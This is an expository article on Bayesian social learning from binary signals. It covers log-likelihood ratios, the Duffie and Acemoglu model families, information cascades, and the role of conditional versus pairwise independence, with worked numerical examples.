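# Bayesian Social Learning from Binary Signals: Log-Likelihood Ratios, Independence and the Failure to Reach the Truth

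## What is social learning, and what does each agent see?

Social learning means revising one's beliefs after watching other people or talking to them. In economic models of social learning, many people, called agents, want to know the same fact, such as the quality of a new product, and each has a little private evidence about it. Economists took up the subject in the 1990s, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of their work. It starts from the observation that if many people have independent pieces of evidence and share them all, they learn the fact almost perfectly. People rarely share all their evidence, though, and much of the theory concerns what happens when they share less.

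### The unknown fact and the private signal

Suppose a new coffee machine is either better or worse than the one most households own. The unknown *state* is H (high) if the new machine is better and L (low) if it is worse. Before anyone tries the machine, everybody gives H the same probability, the *prior*, which is 1/2 in this example.

Each person then tries the machine once in a shop and gets a *binary signal*, 1 for a good trial and 0 for a bad one. The signal can be wrong, because a good machine sometimes performs badly. It matches the state with probability p, so a trial goes well with probability p if the machine is better and 1 − p if it is worse. The examples below use p = 0.7. Given the state, each person's signal is independent of everyone else's.

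One good trial should raise a person's belief in H from 0.5 to 0.7, and one bad trial should lower it to 0.3. In 1,000 product launches with one trial each, 500 of better machines and 500 of worse ones, the better machines would give 350 good trials and the worse ones 150. So the machine is better in 350 of the 500 launches with a good trial, and in 150 of the 500 with a bad one.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this counting, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of L. Write P(signal | H) for the probability of getting that signal when the state is H. Then

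odds of H after the signal = odds of H before the signal × P(signal | H) / P(signal | L)

With an even prior, the odds start at 1, and a good trial multiplies them by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, which gives a probability of 0.7. This belief equals the signal's accuracy because the prior is even. A shopper who has seen most launches disappoint might start at a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1/4. The same good trial raises her odds to 7/12, a probability of about 0.37, so she still thinks the machine is probably worse. A good trial and a bad one cancel, since 7/3 × 3/7 = 1. Most of the theory works with the logarithm of the ratio because logarithms turn such products into sums.

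Good and bad trials can carry different weights. Suppose the first cup is decent 90 percent of the time from a better machine and 60 percent of the time from a worse one. A good trial then multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a bad one divides them by 4. Starting from an even prior, the belief moves to 0.6 after a good trial or 0.2 after a bad one. A signal is *informative* if its probability of being 1 differs between the two states. If the probability is the same in both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief does not change. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), a paper in theoretical computer science, uses such signals as a technical device to represent agents who have no evidence of their own.

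### Signals, beliefs and choices

Suppose one shopper, Nadia, goes back to the shop twice more and has two good trials and one bad one in all. Her odds are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, so her belief is 0.7. Her neighbour Tom wants to learn from her, and he might see her signals, her belief or her choice.

If Nadia describes each trial, Tom has her signals and can treat them as his own. If she says only that she puts the chance of a better machine at 70 percent, he has her belief. He cannot tell whether one trial or three lie behind it, but for judging the machine he does not need to. Knowing that she started from even odds, he can work out that her evidence multiplied them by 7/3, and he can multiply his own odds by the same amount. (This goes wrong if some of her evidence reached her from him, or if both of them heard it from the same friend.)

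Often, though, Tom sees only that Nadia bought the machine. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets the cost of buying at 1/2 and the gain at either 1 or 0, so buying is profitable on average exactly when the belief in H exceeds 1/2. Nadia therefore buys if two of her three trials go well, which gives her a belief of 0.70, or if all three do, which gives her a belief of about 0.93. Tom can't tell these cases apart from her purchase. If he knows that she made three trials, he can work out that most of them go well with probability 0.784 when the machine is better and 0.216 when it is worse. Starting from an even prior, he should raise his belief in H to 0.784 when he sees her buy, which is higher than her own belief in the first case and lower than in the second.

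*Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (2007) models people who each hold a probability but see only which of two options their neighbours pick. How much a choice reveals about a belief depends on how finely choices can vary. In an example from the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent chooses any number between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared distance between that number and the true state, which is either 0 or 1. Her best choice changes whenever her belief does, so anyone who sees the choice can infer the belief. A decision whether to buy reveals much less because it has only two possible outcomes.

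Economists often let agents see only each other's yes-or-no choices, even though these hide a lot. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, explain that an action carries a gain or a penalty for the person who takes it, while a remark need not. Nadia might praise the machine to please a friend who sells it, but she is less likely to buy it for that reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) make the same point about credibility and acknowledge that they are studying the least informative case.

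### Two families of models

Darrell Duffie, a finance scholar at Stanford, and his co-authors let agents disclose their beliefs. Duffie and Manso's *Information Percolation in Large Markets* (2007) models a very large population as a continuum. Each agent starts with some number of 0-or-1 signals, possibly none. Agents then meet at random times, at the same average rate for everyone, with partners drawn at random from the whole population. When two agents meet, each tells the other the probability she now gives to H, which reflects her own signals and whatever her earlier partners passed on. Both leave with the same updated belief, which they share in their next meetings.

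Because the population is a continuum, two agents who meet have almost surely had no earlier contact, even through a chain of other people, so neither hears her own evidence back as if it were new. Duffie and Manso also explain why agents would reveal their beliefs truthfully. In their market example, a buyer who wants protection against the risk asks two informed agents to bid for the right to sell a contract that pays 1 if the state is H. The lower bidder wins, and both agents see the bids. In the symmetric equilibrium each agent bids exactly her probability of H, so her bid reveals her whole belief even though it is an action. Duffie, Giroux and Manso (2010), in *Information Percolation*, keep the same model and add an explicit formula for the distribution of beliefs among the agents at each moment. They prove that beliefs throughout the population converge to the truth, provided that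 a positive fraction of agents starts with an informative signal.

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) works with choices instead. Infinitely many agents act in sequence, each once. Each agent has a private signal, which may be richer than a plain 0 or 1, and sees what some of the earlier agents chose. She then picks one of two options and earns 1 if it matches the state, 0 if it does not. The earlier agents whose choices she sees form her *neighbourhood*. It is drawn at random by a rule that everybody knows, but only she learns who is in it.

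That rule can describe very different networks. The 2008 working paper version gives examples in which each agent sees everyone before her, only her immediate predecessor, or a single earlier agent picked at random. In another example, nobody sees anyone beyond the first few in the queue. Agents know whom they are watching, but a shopper who knows that her sister and two colleagues bought the coffee machine may not know whose purchases those three had seen. Acemoglu and colleagues then ask whether the probability that the n-th agent chooses correctly goes to one as n grows. The answer depends on the network and on how strong private signals can be.

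Agents in both families are Bayesian. They apply the rule for odds correctly to everything they see, and they understand how other agents arrive at their beliefs or choices. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, call these requirements demanding, because each agent needs a reliable model of the world and has to form complicated conjectures about everybody else. The computation can also be hard. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* studies agents on a network who announce a yes-or-no action in each round. As its title indicates, working out the right announcement can be as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially in the size of the problem. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar still use the Bayesian case as a benchmark for judging simpler rules of thumb. It also lets us rule out poor reasoning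 as the cause when agents end up wrong.

### From Condorcet's jury to the herd

The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives an optimistic account of what a group can learn from scattered evidence. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) states it for a group that settles a two-way question by majority vote. If each member is right with the same probability, above 1/2, and independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches one. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a large group tends to be close to each member's probability of being right, which is more than half.

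The probability that the majority is right rises quickly with the size of the group. If each person is right with probability 0.7, a majority of three is right with probability 0.784 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.92. Among 101 people, the majority is wrong about 13 times in a million. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also cite the statistician Francis Galton's report on a 1906 contest at an English agricultural fair, where the median of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was within one percent of the true figure. Condorcet's conditions are strict, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the infallible crowd is a poor approximation of a real electorate, whose members share evidence and therefore share mistakes.

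Condorcet's jurors also vote without seeing one another's votes. In 1992, two independently written papers modelled decision makers who choose in sequence, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. One was Banerjee (1992), *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. The other, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a manuscript and so has some reason to lean towards rejection.

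Restaurants A and B are next to each other, and the prior probability that A is better is 51 percent. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private signal of the same quality, and each sees where the earlier arrivals went. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the first person's favours A, so he goes to A. The second person has a signal for B, but she infers from the first person's choice that he had one for A. The two signals cancel, which leaves her with the prior, and she goes to A as well. She would have gone there with either signal, so her choice gives the third person no information. The third person therefore faces the same decision that she did, and so does everyone after them, so all hundred eat at A.

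If they had pooled their signals, they would have had no doubt that B was better. If each signal is right with probability 0.7, the surplus of 98 signals for B makes the odds in its favour roughly 10^36 to 1. Such a lopsided count is very unlikely, but the failure does not depend on it. When B really is the better restaurant, the first person's signal favours A three times in ten, and whenever it does, the whole queue follows him, whatever the other signals are. A vote among 101 people with signals of the same quality would almost never choose the worse restaurant.

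Everyone in the queue has reasoned correctly, using all the evidence available and choosing the option more likely to be right. Banerjee attributes the bad outcome to the second diner's choice. If she were someone who always followed her own signal, the third person would have learned from her choice that her signal favoured B and would have gone to B, as would everyone after that. Her own chance of the better meal would have fallen only from 51 percent to 49 percent.

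## How are a private signal and observed evidence added into one belief?

In the restaurant queue, the second diner's signal and the first diner's choice cancelled out. Evidence from two sources seldom balances so exactly, so both families of models need a rule for combining the two in any amounts, and they use the same one. The agent converts each piece of evidence into a number, positive if it favours H and negative if it favours L, and adds the numbers.

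### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Suppose an agent has signals s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The rule for odds applies to all of them at once:

odds of H after the signals = odds of H before × P(s₁, …, sₙ | H) / P(s₁, …, sₙ | L)

If the signals are independent given the state, a condition that the next section examines, then the probability of the whole set in either state is the product of the probabilities of the single signals. The ratio on the right is therefore a product of n ratios, one for each signal. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum:

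log-odds after = log-odds before + log P(s₁ | H)/P(s₁ | L) + … + log P(sₙ | H)/P(sₙ | L)

The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds of H. They are zero when the two states are equally probable, positive when H is more probable and negative when L is. If the log-odds are x, the probability of H is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the sum for the log-odds, each term after the first is the *log-likelihood ratio* of one signal.

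Codebreakers used this sum long before economists did. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, written during the Second World War, Turing (2015) estimates the probability that a certain man died of heart failure. One man in five does, so the prior odds are 1/4. The man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. With Turing's invented statistics, these facts multiply the odds by 8/3, 12/5 and 10. Turing converts each factor to decibans by taking ten times its base-10 logarithm, which gives 4.3, 3.8 and 10. Adding these to −6 for the prior odds gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. He preferred logarithms because products in codebreaking could have thousands of factors.

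Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, traces the idea further back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1878 called the logarithm of such a factor the "weight of evidence". Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, estimates that the smallest change in evidence human intuition can detect is about a deciban or half a deciban. One good trial of the coffee machine, with p = 0.7, adds 3.7 decibans.

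### Duffie's type

Duffie and colleagues give the name *type* to the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of all the signals behind an agent's belief. The type, written θ, leaves out the prior:

log-odds of H after the signals = log ν/(1 − ν) + θ

where ν is the prior probability of H. All agents in the model share the same prior, so any difference between their beliefs comes from their types.

The two Duffie papers measure the type in different units. Duffie and Manso use logarithms to base 1/2 and put the probability in state L on top, so that a signal s contributes log₁⸝₂ P(s | L)/P(s | H). A base below 1 reverses the sign of a logarithm, and turning the ratio upside down reverses it again. The contribution is therefore the ordinary base-2 logarithm of P(s | H)/P(s | L), and their formula for the belief is

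P(H | signals) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ν)/ν) × (1/2)^θ)

Adding one to the type in this formula doubles the odds of H. The 2010 paper uses natural logarithms, so adding one multiplies the odds by e, about 2.718. Multiplying a 2007 type by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to a 2010 type. A good trial with p = 0.7 counts for 1.222 in the 2007 paper and 0.847 in the 2010 paper, but the resulting belief is the same. All figures below use natural logarithms.

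### Two kinds of signal

When the signal matches the state with probability 0.7 in both states, a good trial adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to the log-odds and a bad trial subtracts the same amount. The type is the number of good trials minus the number of bad trials, multiplied by 0.847, so someone with six good trials and five bad ones should hold the same belief as someone with a single good trial.

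This shortcut fails when good and bad trials differ in weight. Suppose the better machine makes a decent cup 80 percent of the time and the worse one 40 percent of the time. A good trial is twice as likely with the better machine, so it adds log 2 = 0.693. A bad trial is three times as likely with the worse machine (60 percent versus 20 percent), so it subtracts log 3 = 1.099. The table compares the two signals, starting from an even prior.

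| Good trials | Bad trials | Type, 0.7 and 0.3 | Belief in H | Type, 0.8 and 0.4 | Belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.847 | 0.70 | +0.693 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.847 | 0.30 | −1.099 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | +2.542 | 0.93 | +2.079 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.847 | 0.70 | +0.288 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.847 | 0.70 | −0.118 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | +0.847 | 0.70 | −1.334 | 0.21 |

With the asymmetric signal, three good trials out of five are slight evidence for the worse machine. Each good trial adds 0.693 to the log-likelihood ratio and each bad one subtracts 1.099, so the trials favour the better machine only when more than 61 percent of them are good.

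An uninformative signal adds log 1 = 0, so an agent with only uninformative signals has type zero, however many there are. An agent with no signals also has type zero, as does an agent with one good and one bad symmetric trial.

### What an agent can forget

These three agents have seen different things, but they should all hold the prior belief. In general, the type is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once an agent knows it, the details of the evidence add no information about the state. To see why, consider all sets of results with the same type θ. Each is e^θ times as probable in state H as in state L. Their probabilities relative to one another are therefore the same in both states, so learning which one occurred cannot shift the odds any further.

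Duffie and Manso prove that, in their model, if two separate sets of signals have types θ and φ, then θ + φ is a sufficient statistic for both sets together. So an agent can forget her individual signals and keep one number. She can pass that number on by stating her belief, as Nadia did to Tom, and the listener can recover it by subtracting the prior log-odds from the log-odds of her belief.

Subtracting the shared prior matters whenever that prior is not even. Suppose the shopper whose belief rose from 0.2 to 0.37 after one good trial meets another with the same prior and a good trial of her own, and they tell each other their beliefs. Each has log-odds of −0.539, the sum of −1.386 from the prior and 0.847 from the trial. After they talk, their log-odds should be −1.386 + 0.847 + 0.847 = 0.308, a probability of 0.58, so both should think the machine is probably better, although each doubted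 it before. If they added their log-odds without subtracting the shared prior once, they would count it twice and arrive at a probability of 0.25.

### Why the sum finds the truth

The log-likelihood ratio also measures how good a source of evidence is before any signal arrives. *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) states that the ratio's distributions under two hypotheses contain everything relevant to telling the hypotheses apart. For a binary signal with p = 0.7, the ratio is +0.847 with probability 0.7 if the state is H and 0.3 if the state is L, and otherwise it is −0.847.

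In state H, one signal therefore moves the log-odds on average by

0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339

In state L the average step is −0.339, and its size is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the signal's distributions in the two states. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback–Leibler information* defines this divergence as the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. The divergence can depend on which state is true. With the asymmetric signal, the average step is 0.335 in state H and −0.382 in state L, so evidence builds up a little faster when the machine is worse.

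Any informative signal moves the log-odds toward the truth on average. If the state is H, a signal s multiplies the odds of the false state, L, by P(s | L)/P(s | H). When this factor is averaged using the probabilities P(s | H), those terms cancel, leaving the sum of P(s | L) over all signals, which is 1. In the symmetric example, 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The logarithm of a number x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. Because an informative signal makes the factor vary around its average of 1, the average of its logarithm is below zero. The log-odds of the false state therefore fall on average, and those of the true state rise. According to Good, Turing noticed both that the average factor against a true hypothesis is 1 and that the average weight of evidence for it is never negative, although the physicist J. Willard Gibbs had published the second result as an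 inequality in 1902.

If signals with the same distribution keep arriving, independently given the state, their average log-likelihood ratio converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers, so the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of signals. After 100 signals with p = 0.7 in state H, the log-odds have risen by about 34 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. The prior stays fixed as signals accumulate. A person who starts with a probability of one in a thousand has log-odds of −6.9, which about 20 signals outweigh on average.

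Condorcet's result is a special case. With an even prior and equally accurate symmetric signals, the sum is positive exactly when most of the signals favour H, so a person who sees them all follows the majority. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) uses the same argument as a benchmark for the sequential setting. If every agent could see all her predecessors' signals, the log-odds from those signals would grow linearly on average, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

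Duffie and colleagues apply the idea to a whole population. If a positive fraction of agents starts with at least one informative signal, the average type is positive in state H and negative in state L before any agents meet.

Informative signals can fail to reveal the truth if they weaken too quickly. Suppose the first signal is right with probability 0.7, the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.55, with the margin over one half continuing to halve each time. Their log-likelihood ratios start at 0.847, 0.405, 0.201 and 0.100, and add up to only about 1.65 even if every signal favours H. An agent with an even prior would therefore never raise her belief in H above 0.84.

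### Private belief plus social belief

Acemoglu and colleagues write the rule for a decision in terms of two probabilities. An agent's *private belief* is the probability of H given her own signal alone. Her *social belief* is the probability of H given only what she has observed of others, which in their model means who is in her neighbourhood and what those people chose. Lemma 1 of the 2008 working paper states that she chooses the option suited to H if

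private belief + social belief > 1

and the other option if the sum is below 1. If it equals 1, she is indifferent.

Adding two probabilities looks odd after all the work with logarithms, but with an even prior the two rules are the same. Write q for the private belief and r for the social belief. Because the prior log-odds are zero, log q/(1 − q) is the log-likelihood ratio of her signal and log r/(1 − r) is that of what she has observed. Her signal is independent of those observations given the state, so her final log-odds are the sum of the two. She should choose H when

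log q/(1 − q) + log r/(1 − r) > 0

which means that q/(1 − q) × r/(1 − r) is greater than 1. Multiplying out gives qr > (1 − q)(1 − r). The right-hand side is 1 − q − r + qr, and cancelling qr from both sides leaves q + r > 1.

In the earlier example, Tom sees Nadia buy the coffee machine and knows that she tried it three times, so his social belief is 0.784. If his own single trial goes badly, his private belief is 0.3. The two beliefs sum to 1.084, which is above 1, so he buys. In log-likelihood ratios, Nadia's purchase contributes 1.289 and his bad trial contributes −0.847. The total is 0.442, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61. If he had had two bad trials, his private belief would have been 0.155 and the sum 0.939, so he would not have bought.

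The sum of the two beliefs determines the agent's choice, but not how confident the agent should be. Beliefs of 0.542 and 0.542 add up to 1.084, as do beliefs of 0.1 and 0.984, but the first pair gives a final belief of 0.58 and the second gives 0.87. Calculating the final belief requires adding log-likelihood ratios instead.

The threshold of 1 also depends on the even prior. For the two shoppers who began at 0.2, a private belief of 0.37 and a social belief of 0.37 add up to only 0.74, although their combined evidence makes H more probable than L. Both beliefs include the prior, so adding them counts it twice. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) avoids this by putting the prior into only one term. Its "social likelihood" is the prior log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of the observed choices, and its "private likelihood" covers the agent's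 own signals. With two states and two actions, an agent who cares only about the present payoff chooses according to the sign of the sum.

### Hearing the total and having to infer it

An agent in Duffie's model gets the number she needs directly from her partner, whose stated belief reveals his type. In Acemoglu's model, the agent has to calculate the social term herself. For each choice she sees, she must work out how probable it would have been in state H and in state L. These probabilities depend on what the chooser had seen.

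When everybody sees all earlier choices, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues define the contribution of one choice as the log of the ratio of its probability in state H to its probability in state L, both calculated for an agent who faces the current social log-odds. Suppose that Nadia and then a second shopper, Priya, each try the machine three times with p = 0.7, and that Priya also sees Nadia buy. Nadia's purchase again adds 1.289, so Priya starts at 1.289. Two bad trials and one good one would subtract only 0.847, so she would still buy. She refuses only if all three trials go badly, which happens with probability 0.027 in state H and 0.343 in state L.

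Priya's purchase therefore has probability 0.973 in state H and 0.657 in state L, and it adds 0.393 to the social log-odds. A refusal would lower the log-odds by 2.542. An onlooker who sees both Nadia and Priya buy should give the second purchase less than a third of the weight of the first, even though the two women had equally good private evidence. If Priya stated her belief instead, the onlooker would learn the combined type of all six trials, hers and Nadia's, only if Nadia had also stated hers.

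Observed choices can even be evidence against the option they seem to support. Acemoglu and colleagues construct an example with eight agents whose private signals vary in strength. Agents 2 to 7 each see only agent 1's choice, and agent 8 sees all seven earlier choices. Agent 1 is right with probability 3/4. Agents 2 to 7 are each right with probability 15/16 if agent 1 was right and 7/16 if agent 1 was wrong.

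Suppose that agents 1 to 4 choose L and agents 5 to 7 choose H. Agent 1's choice adds log(1/3) = −1.099 to agent 8's log-likelihood ratio for H. Agents 2 to 4 each add only log(9/15) = −0.511, because they would often have followed agent 1 even if he was wrong. Agents 5 to 7 each add log 7 = 1.946, because going against agent 1 is seven times as probable if he was wrong as if he was right. The total is 3.207, so agent 8's social belief in H is 0.961, although four of the seven agents chose L.

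If agent 1 chooses H instead and the other choices stay the same, agents 2, 3 and 4 become the dissenters. Every term changes sign or swaps places with its opposite, and the total becomes −3.207. Agent 8 now sees four choices of H instead of three, yet her social belief in H falls to 0.039.

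## Why must signals be independent given the truth?

Adding log-likelihood ratios gives the right belief if the signals are independent given the state. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume this independence in their simplest model of a queue, and Duffie assumes a version of it in his papers. When the assumption fails, the sum can overstate or understate the evidence, and an agent who sees only the signals cannot tell which.

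### Where the sum uses the condition

For any two signals, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(s₁, s₂ | H) = P(s₁ | H) × P(s₂ | s₁, H)

where the last factor is the probability of the second signal given both the state and the first signal. The same holds with L in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

log-likelihood ratio of both signals = log P(s₁ | H)/P(s₁ | L) + log P(s₂ | s₁, H)/P(s₂ | s₁, L)

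This is true however closely the signals are related. The addition rule replaces the last term with log P(s₂ | H)/P(s₂ | L), the log-likelihood ratio of the second signal on its own. The replacement makes no difference if the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that in either state, learning one signal does not change the probability of the other. Tom's trial should go well with probability 0.7 if the coffee machine is better and 0.3 if it is worse, whether or not Nadia's trial went well.

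Their results will still tend to agree, because both depend on the machine. Conditional independence requires only that their errors be unrelated.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Duffie and Manso assume that the signals of any one agent are independent conditional on the state. They describe the signals of two different agents only as "independent", without mentioning the state, and Duffie and colleagues use the same wording in 2010. Duffie, Manso and Malamud (2012), in a set of lecture slides titled *Information Percolation in Segmented Markets*, instead call the signals "essentially pairwise X-conditionally independent", where X is the state. The two wordings are not equivalent, because two informative signals that are independent given the state are never unconditionally independent.

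To prove this, let the first signal be 1 with probability a_H in state H and a_L in state L, and let b_H and b_L be the same probabilities for the second signal. The prior probability of H is ν. If the signals are independent given the state, then

P(both are 1) = ν a_H b_H + (1 − ν) a_L b_L

Outright independence would make this equal to the product of the two overall probabilities, which is

[ν a_H + (1 − ν) a_L] × [ν b_H + (1 − ν) b_L]

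Multiplying out the product and subtracting it from the first expression leaves the covariance of the two signals:

covariance = ν(1 − ν)(a_H − a_L)(b_H − b_L)

The covariance between the two signals is zero only if the prior is already certain or one of the signals is uninformative. With p = 0.7 and an even prior, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. Nadia's and Tom's trials both go well with probability 0.29, compared with 0.25 if they were unconditionally independent. A good trial for Nadia makes it more likely that the machine is better, which raises the probability that Tom's trial will go well from 0.5 to 0.58.

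Outright independence is more natural when the signals concern causes of the state. Suppose the machine has a pump and a grinder, and each is good with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The machine is better than the old one with probability 0.9 if both parts are good, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Nadia inspects the pump and Tom inspects the grinder. Learning only that the pump is good raises the probability of a better machine to 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, so each inspection is as informative as one trial. If both parts are good, adding the two log-likelihood ratios gives a belief of 0.845, but the correct probability is 0.9.

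The sum is too low because the two parts are dependent given the state. Among better machines, 70 percent have a good grinder, but only 64 percent of those with a good pump do. Among worse machines, 30 percent have a good grinder, but only 17 percent of those with a good pump do. After a good pump, a good grinder therefore adds log(0.643/0.167) = 1.350 to the log-likelihood ratio, compared with 0.847 on its own. In each state the covariance between the parts is −0.04, which cancels the 0.04 that arises because both parts are related to the state.

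Such cancellation is possible only in small groups. If signals are unconditionally independent, the squares of their correlations with the state cannot add up to more than 1. With an even prior, a signal that is right with probability 0.7 has a correlation of 0.4 with the state, which squares to 0.16, so at most six people could hold such signals. Hammond and Sun's *The Essential Equivalence of Pairwise and Mutual Conditional Independence* proves that if almost all pairs in a continuum of random variables are unconditionally independent, then almost all pairs are also independent given any further information of an ordinary kind, such as the state. By the covariance formula, at least one signal in almost every pair would then be uninformative, so almost nobody in Duffie's population would have useful evidence. The 2010 paper assumes that a positive fraction of agents have such evidence, so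 "independent" there must mean independent given the state.

### Three signals that are independent in pairs

The 2012 slides require conditional independence only for pairs of signals, which is not enough when an agent has three. Suppose that in state L the three signals are independent fair coin tosses. In state H the first two are also independent fair coin tosses, but the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ, so the number of 1s is always even.

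In both states each signal is 1 with probability 1/2, and knowing one signal does not help to predict another. Each signal has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so adding the three ratios leaves a prior of 0.5 unchanged. But an agent who sees all three signals can learn from whether the number of 1s is odd or even. An odd number is impossible in state H, so it proves the state is L. An even number always occurs in state H and occurs half the time in state L, so it doubles the odds of H and raises the belief in H to 0.67.

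The same thing can happen when every signal is informative. Suppose three trials are fully independent in state H, and each goes well with probability 0.7. In state L, each goes well with probability 0.3, and the possible results have the following probabilities.

| Good trials among three, state L | If fully independent | If independent only in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.270 |
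| 1 | 0.441 | 0.360 |
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.370 |

In the last column, sequences with the same number of good trials are equally probable. Any two trials then both go well with probability 0.09, as they would if they were independent. But the three trials never all go well, so three good trials prove that the machine is better. Adding their log-likelihood ratios would give a belief of only 0.93 that it is.

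Adding log-likelihood ratios therefore requires *mutual* conditional independence, which means that the probability of any combination of signals in a given state is the product of their separate probabilities in that state. Sun (1998), in *The almost equivalence of pairwise and mutual independence*, credits Bernstein with the classic example of three events that are independent only in pairs, and adds that for any number m, there are m dependent events such that any m − 1 of them are mutually independent. So checking smaller groups of signals cannot guarantee that a whole finite collection is independent.

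In a continuum of random variables, however, pairwise independence is nearly enough for mutual independence. Sun proves that if almost all pairs are independent, then almost all groups of n variables are mutually independent, for every finite n. Hammond and Sun prove the same for conditional independence.

These theorems allow exceptions, but only in a negligible share of all groups. The even-number rule shows why exceptions must be rare. If the rule applied to Nadia, Tom and Priya, and also to Nadia, Tom and a fourth shopper, then Priya and the fourth shopper would always have the same signal, so their signals would not be independent. Each pair can therefore belong to at most one trio that follows the rule. Among n people, such trios make up at most 1/(n − 2) of all trios, or about one in a thousand when n is 1,000.

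At any given time, an agent in Duffie's model has received evidence, directly or through others, from a finite number of people drawn at random from the whole population. In almost all such groups, the members' signals are mutually independent given the state, so the pairwise condition on the slides is enough to justify adding their log-likelihood ratios. Sun mentions this kind of use, in which successive random draws from a weakly dependent population behave like independent variables.

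A continuum of independent signals also needs unusual mathematics. Sun shows that when the space of agents and the space of chance outcomes are combined in the standard way, almost all pairs of signals can be independent only if almost every signal is a constant. The 2012 slides avoid this by enlarging the set of events that have probabilities. They then use an exact law of large numbers, which implies that exactly 70 percent of agents with a p = 0.7 signal receive a 1 in state H.

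### When signals share a source

Dependence between real people's signals often arises because their evidence has a common origin. Suppose Nadia tries the machine, and Tom's signal repeats hers with probability 1/2 and otherwise comes from a fresh trial. Both signals are good with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 in state H and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 in state L. Two good signals therefore justify a belief in H of 0.753, rather than the 0.845 that adding their separate log-likelihood ratios would give. After Nadia's good signal, Tom's adds only log(0.85/0.65) = 0.268, less than a third of what it would add alone.

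Copying weakens the evidence from two signals only when they agree. If instead his signal is bad after her good one, it cannot be a copy, so it counts in full and the two cancel exactly as they would if they were independent.

The next table extends the example to a chain of ten people who all have good signals. Each person after the first copies the one before with the stated probability.

| Probability of copying | Value of a second good signal | Belief after two | Belief after ten |
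|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.9998 |
| 0.25 | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.753 | 0.963 |
| 0.75 | 0.114 | 0.723 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

In the bottom row, nine more signals add nothing to the first. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) makes the same observation about its theorem that agents can learn faster together than alone. The theorem assumes independence across agents, because nobody would gain from watching people whose signals were perfectly correlated with her own.

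As long as copying is not certain, a long enough chain still leads to the truth, but an error that everybody shares can prevent this. Suppose all the shoppers try the same display unit, which is typical of its kind with probability 0.9 and otherwise performs like a machine of the other kind. A single trial on it is right with probability 0.66. After two good trials, the correct belief that the machine is better is 0.78. Adding the log-likelihood ratios as if the trials were independent gives 0.79, so the mistake hardly matters. After ten good trials, the correct belief is 0.90, but adding gives 0.999. Further trials reveal more about the display unit, but they can never raise the correct belief above 0.9.

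### Correlated signals in a queue

The effect of copying is less predictable when people see only one another's choices. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) studies a queue in which each person sees all the earlier choices. Each person's signal repeats the previous person's with a fixed probability and is otherwise a fresh draw. Eventually everyone makes the same choice, which may be the wrong one. In the paper's main example, the prior probability of H is 0.6 and each signal is right with probability 0.7.

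Awaya and Krishna prove that more copying does not always make a wrong herd more probable. The probability rises with copying over short ranges but drops suddenly at infinitely many points. If all the signals were identical, the whole queue would be wrong whenever the first person was, which happens with probability 0.3. Awaya and Krishna's formula gives these values for the example.

| Probability of copying | Probability of a wrong herd |
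|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 |
| just under 1/3 | 0.252 |
| just over 1/3 | 0.223 |
| 1/2 | 0.247 |
| just under 1 | 0.258 |
| 1 | 0.300 |

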